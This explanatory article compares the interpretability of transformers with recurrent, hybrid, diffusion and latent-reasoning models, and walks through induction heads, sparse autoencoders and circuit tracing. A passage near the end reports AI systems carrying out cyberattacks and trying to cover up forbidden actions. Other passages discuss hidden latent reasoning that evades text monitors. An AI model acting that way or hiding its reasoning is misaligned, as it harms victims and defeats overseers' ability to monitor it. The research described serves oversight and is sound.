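# How interpretable transformer language models are compared with alternative architectures

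## How transformers and their alternatives process text, and what it means to interpret them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Nearly all leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Interpretability is the effort to find out what a network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large transformer produces an answer. Several other designs now compete with the transformer or modify it. Whether any of them is easier to understand depends on how it works and on what one hopes to learn about it.

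### One step of a transformer

A transformer operates on tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words that need not correspond to units of meaning. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models had trouble with long sums.

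A table stores an embedding for each token. The embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts, so "age" is near "epoch" and far from "coffee". Each token has only one entry, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the rest of the network has to distinguish the two meanings.

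That work happens in a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, also known as an MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron". Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Writing $h_{\ell-1}$ for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step, the whole layer is

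$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between all the layers that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the layers only add to the stream, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of every block's contribution. Researchers can therefore ask what each block contributed, which is a large part of why they find the transformer tractable, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains in its survey of the field.

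Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its result to the stream. For every token, a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head then computes a score for how much the current token should draw on an earlier one. The score is the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

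Suppose the text so far is "cat slept it", and a head working on "it" gives scores of 2 to "cat", 0 to "slept" and 0 to "it". Softmax takes the exponentials of the scores, which are 7.39, 1 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 9.39, to get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions. If the value vectors were only two numbers long, with (10, 0) for "cat", (0, 10) for "slept" and (0, 0) for "it", the mixture would be roughly (7.9, 1.1). Another learned matrix converts this to the full width of the residual stream and adds it to the vector for "it", which then carries much information about the cat. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so a score of 4 for "cat" would have raised its weight to 0.96.

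The queries and keys in that calculation determine where the head draws information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study these two parts independently, even though efficient code computes them together.

The feed-forward block treats each token on its own. In the original design it computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

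Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, which in the first transformers replaced negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a column in $W_2$, a fixed direction that the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward blocks transform it and often supply stored facts. Many current models split the feed-forward block into "experts" and use a small router to select a few of them for each token.

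After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the step again. Elhage and colleagues note that even without the layers, the embedding table and the final matrix can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything that depends on more than the current token has to come from the layers.

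### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who has a model's file can inspect every number in this procedure, and the formulas fit on a page, but they don't show what the numbers are for. Developers write the formulas and the training routine, in which the network predicts the next token of existing text and an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights to make the actual token a little more probable. Nobody chooses the resulting weights. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

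Size makes this worse. LongCat-2.5, one of the largest models with a published design, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion take part in processing any given token. But size is probably not the deepest difficulty. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The compiled program is complete, and each instruction is in plain view, yet the names and comments that told a human reader what the parts were doing are gone. A trained network never had any. No neuron comes with a label, and when researchers look at what activates one, they often find several concepts with no apparent connection. (One hypothesis, superposition, is that the network overlaps more features than it has neurons to hold them.)

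Even small networks can be hard to interpret with confidence. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. All three teams could see every weight, so more access would not have settled their disagreement over which description of the weights was right.

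### The alternatives

Before 2017 the usual network for text was recurrent. A recurrent model goes through the tokens in order and carries what it has read in a state of fixed size. The older kinds were slow to train and, as Millière and Buckner recall, struggled with long texts. Recent ones, among them Mamba and RWKV, remove much of the first handicap. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, explain how: the designers restricted the rule that updates the state to a form that lets a computer process many positions in parallel during training. In a state-space model such as Mamba the rule is linear:

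$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$, $y_t$ is its output, and $h_t$ is now the recurrent state, not the residual stream. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ controls what the new token adds, and $C_t$ controls what the layer reads from the state. If the state is a single number, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = C = 1$ for every token, then the inputs 8, 0, 0 produce the states 8, 4, 2. Mamba's innovation was to make the update depend on the input, so one token can leave the state nearly unchanged and another can almost erase it.

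Writing the rule out for three tokens shows how this differs from attention:

$$y_3 = C_3\,(A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3).$$

Earlier tokens still contribute with different weights. But the weight on the first token is a product that includes everything the layer did in between, whereas an attention head keeps the first token's key and value and compares the current token with it directly. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes Mamba as compressing all past context into the fixed state. This keeps the work per new token constant however long the text grows, which *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) gives as the main attraction of the family. Like transformers, Mamba and RWKV stack their layers around a residual stream, so researchers can examine both the residual stream,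 which passes from layer to layer, and the state, which passes from token to token.

Hybrid models combine both mechanisms. *Retrievit* (2026) compares two ways of doing so. One interleaves the layers, placing a transformer block after every few state-space blocks. The other runs the two side by side in each layer and merges their outputs through a learned gate. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, presents five small open models that use interleaving, with 80% recurrent layers and 20% full-attention layers.

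Hybrids are the alternative that developers have adopted at scale. The LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, maintained by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, covered 138 cards for models with published designs in early December 2026. Of these, 23 pair attention with linear-attention or similar recurrent layers, and another 9 use Mamba or related recurrent layers. Only one model, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention, which leaves 31 hybrids, a little over a fifth of the total. They include Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters and Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion. The tally counts cards rather than model families, so developers with many releases weigh more heavily. Still, anyone who asks in 2026 whether "recurrent models" are readable is mostly asking about models that also contain attention.

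A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of tokens and then revises it, rather than generating one token at a time as a standard transformer does. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version in detail. The model starts from a "canvas" of random tokens. At each step it predicts every position at once, keeps the tokens it assigns high confidence and randomizes the rest. This takes at most 48 steps, and usually 12 to 16. The model also passes a vector for each position to the next step, which blends the embeddings of the most likely tokens. Its layers come from Gemma 4, an ordinary transformer, except that each position in the canvas can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. According to Google's *DiffusionGemma* announcement, the model handles 256 tokens in parallel, is still experimental, and produces lower-quality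 output than standard Gemma 4, which the company recommends where quality matters most.

The last alternative concerns reasoning that takes many steps. One pass through a model's layers can do only a limited amount of computation, enough for what Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls a snap answer. For harder problems, current models use a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps as ordinary tokens that become input for later passes. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, likens this to jotting down one's working on a maths problem. Through attention, later tokens can draw on internal vectors from earlier ones, but that information only moves up through the layers. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a written token, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17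 bits.

In latent reasoning, a model passes internal vectors back into its own layers without writing anything down in between. The contents of these vectors are popularly nicknamed "neuralese". One version, the looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. It is hard to establish how widely companies use such designs. Hashim relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. A week later, after the model's release, Raschka (2026) still classed the talk about its architecture as rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

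### Four things one may want to read

"Can you interpret it?" is several questions, and an architecture can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Interpreting a model can mean finding the role of a component, such as what a particular neuron responds to or which information a particular attention head moves. Researchers form a hypothesis by observing the component, then test it by ablation, which means switching the component off or replacing its output. People usually have this kind of interpretation in mind when they compare a network to a machine with parts.

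A different aim is to read a snapshot of the model's state, such as what the residual stream holds for the token "it" halfway up the stack, or what Mamba's state holds after a thousand tokens. Engels and colleagues call success at this "variable transparency". They separate it from "algorithmic transparency", which is the ability to use the snapshots to reconstruct the procedure that led from one to the next. The distinction is useful because researchers can understand every snapshot they have and still be unable to reconstruct the procedure if too many steps between the snapshots are missing.

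Another way to interpret a model is to read its written reasoning, or chain of thought. This requires no access to the network's internals, and a second model can do it for millions of conversations. The practical measure is monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes. A chain of thought may be monitorable without being a faithful record of the computation, so monitorability and faithfulness should be tested separately.

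DiffusionGemma's results differ across these criteria, so a single verdict of "transparent" or "opaque" would be misleading. Engels and colleagues found that they could restrict the vectors passed between steps to a handful of likely tokens per position without hurting the model's benchmark results. Those tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, which makes the vectors fairly readable. The procedure is harder to follow than in an ordinary transformer, because any position can change at any step and later words can influence earlier ones. Monitorability was about the same as for Gemma 4.

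A recurrent layer keeps everything it retains about the past in one state of fixed size, which could make it easier to inspect than a transformer's record, which grows with every token. But a recurrent layer doesn't compute an explicit table of weights showing which tokens it drew on, as an attention head does. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether these attention weights explain a model's output. For recurrent states, Barez and colleagues list basic questions that are still open, including how the state stores information and how to trace a cause through successive updates.

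### Reading a finished model, or building a readable one

Most interpretability research begins after training. Researchers take a model that was trained for performance and apply tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite the model's activations as a few active features. This lets them work on the models people actually use, but with some of the most popular tools they are studying a stand-in for the model. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations, so a mechanism found in the stand-in may be absent from the original, or vice versa.

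The other approach is to constrain the network before or during training so that its parts are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues reserve the phrase "interpretability by design" for structural constraints, such as forcing most weights or activations to be zero. They treat concept bottleneck models separately, because people traditionally choose the concepts in advance and every prediction has to pass through them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by contrast, presents a diffusion language model with a concept module between the transformer and the output layer, and describes it as interpretable by construction. Both methods can reduce accuracy, either because of the sparsity itself or because the chosen concepts omit something the task needs, and neither helps interpret a model already in use.

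This choice is independent of the choice of architecture. For example, a developer can train a sparse transformer, and a researcher can analyze a Mamba model after training. Much of the disagreement about which models are interpretable arises because people differ on both choices and want to understand different things about the models.

Elhage and colleagues started out hoping to reverse-engineer trained transformers into something like source code. Developers of sparse and concept-based models argue that transparency must be built in during training, because tools applied afterwards recover too little of it. Others argue that models without attention are at least as readable, and this view is supported by Paulo and colleagues' finding that most of the transformer tools they tried also work on Mamba and RWKV. People concerned with oversight value the transformer because it must put long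 reasoning into words, which a monitor can check. Some philosophers of mind have long argued that thought needs symbols with a structure of their own, so interpreters should look for such structure in any network. Critics reply that networks can generalise flexibly without it.

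## The view that a trained transformer can be understood by taking it apart

Researchers who try to reverse-engineer a transformer have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can record every activation in the network, change any one of them and run the same sentence again. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* makes the basic argument that whoever runs the model can see all its simulated neurons and the connections between them, so it seems possible to work out from these what the network is doing.

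Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says that developers can currently discover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) only by trial and error, and that looking inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically. He adds that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm.

The best evidence that the approach can work comes from very small models, where researchers have recovered an algorithm from the weights and used it to predict the model's behaviour.

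### Two heads that continue a repeated phrase

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had one or two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. In a one-layer model, a head can do little more than link an earlier token and the current token to a likely next one, as in "keep … in" followed by "mind". The model is therefore roughly a huge table of such triples, and its design predictably causes errors that would look arbitrary from the outputs alone. What a head adds to the output depends only on the earlier token it draws on, so a head that uses "keep" to raise the probability of "mind" after "in", and of "bay" after "at", must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

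Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model the way one might understand a large database. They can fully explain how it works, but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

With two layers, heads can build on each other's results. For example, if "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text, two heads can work together to predict "Curie" when "Marie" appears again. More generally, they predict B after the sequence … A B … A.

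The first is a previous-token head in layer one. At every position, it puts most of its attention weight on the token just before. At the first "Curie", it therefore copies information about "Marie" into the residual stream, so the vector there encodes both tokens.

The second is the induction head, in layer two. At the later "Marie", it computes a query from that token. Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head added, so the key at the first "Curie" encodes "Marie". The query matches this key, so the head puts most of its attention on "Curie". Its value and output matrices then copy that token forward, raising the score of "Curie" as the next word.

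The same thing can be written in symbols. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of token $j$, and let $M$ be the matrix through which the first head copies a token's vector. After layer one, the residual vector at position $j$ is roughly $e_j + M e_{j-1}$. The part of the induction head's score that matters, for current position $n$ and earlier position $j$, is

$$s_{nj} \approx (W_Q e_n)\cdot(W_K M e_{j-1}).$$

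Training shapes the matrices so that this number is large when token $n$ and token $j-1$ are the same. In a one-layer model, the key at "Curie" could contain only "Curie" itself. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. When the current token has not occurred before, the head puts its weight on the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

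To test this account, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which is useless on such a sequence, yet the induction heads still picked out the right earlier positions. This is good evidence, because the hypothesis predicted what would happen on input unlike anything in the training data. (Mamba can also continue repeated sequences, without any attention heads, so induction by itself doesn't favour the transformer.)

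The toy models left out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress on these blocks and called this a major weakness of their work.

### Neurons with several meanings, and superposition

The obvious way to study a feed-forward block is to look at its neurons one at a time. Many early attempts found neurons with no single meaning, which researchers call polysemantic. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous one was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

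The leading explanation became superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The residual stream also seems to have too few dimensions for what it carries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

A small example shows how three features can fit into two numbers. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

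$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

One can check whether a feature is present by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three features' directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as the neurons in early transformers do, gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

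If the first two features are present together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features show up at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and none of them can be detected. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

Neither of the two numbers has a clear meaning by itself, even though the model represents three distinct features. The first number is 1 when feature one is present and −0.5 when either of the others is, so a researcher would struggle to label it. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that image model and that most of its neurons can be interpreted, but the hypothesis influenced the tools that the field built next.

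### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder uses $z$ to rebuild the original:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d.$$

ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ says how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

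$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns.

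If the decoder has already found the three directions in the example above, the list $z = (1, 0, 0)$ rebuilds the vector (1, 0) exactly. So does (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the three directions add up to zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first list has a penalty of 0.1 and the second a penalty of 0.25, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. But the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong its features are. The list (0.95, 0, 0) rebuilds the vector less accurately, yet its total loss is 0.0975, compared with 0.1 for the exact list (1, 0, 0). Later versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries and dropping the penalty.

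Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature. They can test the name by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, and seeing how the output changes. This works on large models too. In 2024, Anthropic published work on a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet on its interpretability research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

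### Linking features into a circuit

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. To study how the features at one layer produce those at the next, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Each transcoder feature has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the stream, so researchers can run the model with transcoders in place of the feed-forward blocks.

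Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* credits two 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with the method that builds on this. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on one prompt. Researchers run the prompt and then hold every attention weight at the value it had. Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers then remain between one feature and a later one, so each contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the later one.

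Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to an "Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5. A "capital city" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 contributes another 0.8. If the "Austin" feature receives 2.5 in total, the remaining 0.2 comes from minor features or from an "error node", which represents what the transcoders failed to reproduce. Researchers remove the weak links to make the graph easier to read, then check in the original model whether suppressing "Texas" changes the answer.

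The graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't explain how they came about. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku where this was the main thing to explain. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

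They followed the failure through the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option. With the harmful sentence in place, features that detect harm feed into the keys, and a feature associated with refusal becomes active on the query side. Their product lowers the attention score of the correct answer. After softmax, such a drop can greatly reduce the attention weight. In the earlier example with "cat", lowering the score from 2 to 0 would have cut its weight from 0.79 to 0.33. The heads then carry over too little information about the correct option, and the model often gives the other letter.

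To test this account, Goel and colleagues subtracted the refusal feature on the query side. Accuracy returned to 93%, or about 120 questions. This one feature therefore caused most of the failures, and the researchers had found it by tracing the mechanism. The experiment is weaker evidence for each separate step, since removing a refusal feature might also help in some other way. The team asks readers to treat the result like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

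### Attention heads as Python programs

Code is more exact than a label such as "refusal", which two people may understand differently. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) produced a short Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

They first recorded each head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Then they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights and asked it to write a function that takes only the text and returns the full table of weights. They scored the function, showed Claude where the function did best and worst, and asked for one revision. The whole library took fewer than 4,000 attempts and cost about $150.

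The score measures how much the real table $A$ and the predicted table $\hat{A}$ overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

If a head gives two tokens the weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%. The main text reports an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, using the best program in the library for each head, but the appendix gives 61%. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, so the library is better seen as a collection of common patterns than as 1,664 separate discoveries.

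In a more telling test, Hayes and colleagues ran the models with programs in place of some attention heads, replacing the best-matched heads first. With a quarter of the heads replaced in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models did about as well as before until 30 to 40% of the heads had been replaced. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the choice of program clearly mattered.

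Deleting heads is a tougher comparison, because many attention heads contribute little, often putting nearly all their weight on the first token. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. On the benchmarks, GPT-2 scored nearly the same with either treatment until about half its heads were gone. So part of the headline result concerns heads that contribute little. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are stronger evidence, because the programs gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested.

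The programs also replace only a head's attention weights, leaving its value and output matrices and the feed-forward blocks unchanged. BERT was the hardest model to describe, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to its use of context on both sides of a word. Such programs may also be hard to write for text diffusion models, which use context in the same way.

### Where the tools fall short

The people who build these tools don't consider the problem solved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between researchers from more than a dozen institutions, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviews what remains to be done.

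One problem is that sparse autoencoders leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder into a language model's residual stream at a single layer usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires inserting autoencoders at many layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

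Bushnaq thinks many people missed the problem because papers report the loss (the training measure of prediction error) on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but improving from 2.0 to 1.5 takes much more computing power than improving from 5.0 to 4.5. Leo Gao largely agreed in the replies, but wanted autoencoders to be judged also on how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that converting loss into computing power is hard to do properly, and that the field did not know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality. For safety work, a small average error isn't very reassuring, since the missing part could include the rare feature an investigator is looking for.

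Each attribution graph also describes only one prompt. A graph for the Dallas question doesn't show whether the model uses the same steps for Houston, or when the question is in French. To find out, researchers have to trace many prompts and look for what the graphs share. The explanation of the induction head isn't tied to one prompt, because it comes from the weights and held up on random sequences. So far the most general explanations are of toy models, and explanations of large models tend to apply only to particular inputs.

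The results also depend on the dictionary, the set of features that the autoencoder happened to learn. In the three-feature example, when features one and two are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and describing it with two active features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for a fourth column, training can add one in exactly this direction, which reduces the penalty to $\lambda$. The autoencoder then lists "one and two together" as a separate feature, although the model has only three. A larger dictionary can therefore give a different list of features without being more accurate, and a circuit drawn from that list will differ too. This is a concrete form of the worry that Barez and colleagues raised about studying a stand-in for the model.

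### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025. Its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, says the team now works on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and uses experiments to measure progress. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team tests its ideas on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems it hopes to solve and can show whether a method works on current models.

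Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote full decomposition, described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had been a long-term programme to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it is also studying what models do at other levels of description.

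One reason Lindsey gives is that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss problems. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect internal activations. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what the model was representing when it acted and what in the context led to the action.

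These reasons are about urgency and don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. But they weaken any case for the transformer based on the prospect of full decomposition, because two of the leading teams are no longer working mainly towards it. Those teams still look inside transformers, but with tools they can judge by whether they help with a particular task.

One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, using only one matrix per layer. Anthropic's researchers compute each matrix by averaging Jacobians over many positions in text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when an input number changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average, so the new method groups similar activations, fits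 a matrix to each group and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad groups. In their evaluations, the new lens was more reliable than the old one at revealing the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

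## The view that transparency must be built in during training

Every tool in the last section is applied to a network trained only to predict text. Guide Labs, the company behind the language model Steerling-8B, thinks this is why the tools fall short. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep concepts separate, so a researcher who looks for separate concepts afterwards may find ones that the network doesn't use.

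A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect something in a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Guide Labs has similar doubts about sparse autoencoders, citing Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders with different random starting points learned different features, and that random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on some standard tests.

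Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that current methods get readable circuits by hiding complicated computations inside units that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit's shape may partly reflect the choice of units. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, estimated how much of a language model's network takes part in a prediction and found that the computation is generally dense, especially when the next token is rare. If a prediction depends on a large part of the network, any short explanation has to leave a lot out.

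Guide Labs also argues that equally accurate networks can work quite differently inside, so even a correct explanation describes one arbitrary result of training. This point seems weaker, because someone investigating a deployed model wants to know how that model works, even if another training run would have produced a different one.

Together these arguments show that explanations fitted after training aren't guaranteed to be correct, but not that they are usually wrong. The account of induction heads, for example, remained accurate on random sequences. A model designed to be readable needs to pass the same kind of test.

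### Setting most of the weights to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. In an ordinary feed-forward block, each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few of them, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept across many places.

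The network is a small transformer in the style of GPT-2 that learns to predict Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the limit were two weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update is large enough. Training begins with all the weights in use and lowers the limit gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

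Gao and colleagues also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network. They give the model a table of which token tends to follow which, so that it doesn't have to use scarce weights to store this information.

Even a sparse network does many things, so the next step is to isolate the part that performs one task. The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. The parts they select from, called nodes, are very small: one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. A pruning program learns which nodes to keep by minimising

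$$L = L_{\text{task}} + c\,k,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction error on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $c$ is the price of keeping one. The program freezes each discarded node at its average activation over the training text, so the node still outputs something but no longer responds to the input. The team then takes the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which is what a model would get by giving the right token a probability of about 86% every time.

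### How the model closes a quotation mark

In one task, a string in the code opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In `print("hello`, for example, the tokenizer treats the bracket and the opening quote as one token, and two neurons in the first feed-forward block respond to it. One is positive for either kind of opening quote, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

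An attention head in layer 10 combines the two signals. It uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the position where the string opened, and the second neuron's output as its value, which encodes the type of quote at that position. The query is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the text.

As a made-up example, suppose the head gives a score of 4 to the opening quote and 0 to each of nine other tokens. After softmax, the opening quote has a weight of about 0.86. If the second neuron outputs 1 for a double quote, the head adds 0.86 at the current position, and later weights turn this into a higher score for a closing double quote. If the neuron outputs −1 for a single quote, the head adds −0.86, and the later weights favor a closing single quote instead.

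The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The others may matter in other kinds of code. Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes respond to across the whole training distribution and found that some, but not all, have only one meaning.

### A circuit that predicts mistakes

A second circuit gives better evidence, because the researchers used it to predict errors nobody had seen. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention channel is active at each opening bracket, and one attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head uses a high average to detect a nested list.

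Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the list's length. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the model can tell a nested list from a flat one. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should treat it as flat. When Gao and colleagues tested the complete model rather than just the pruned circuit, it made this mistake on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so those models may use a similar method.

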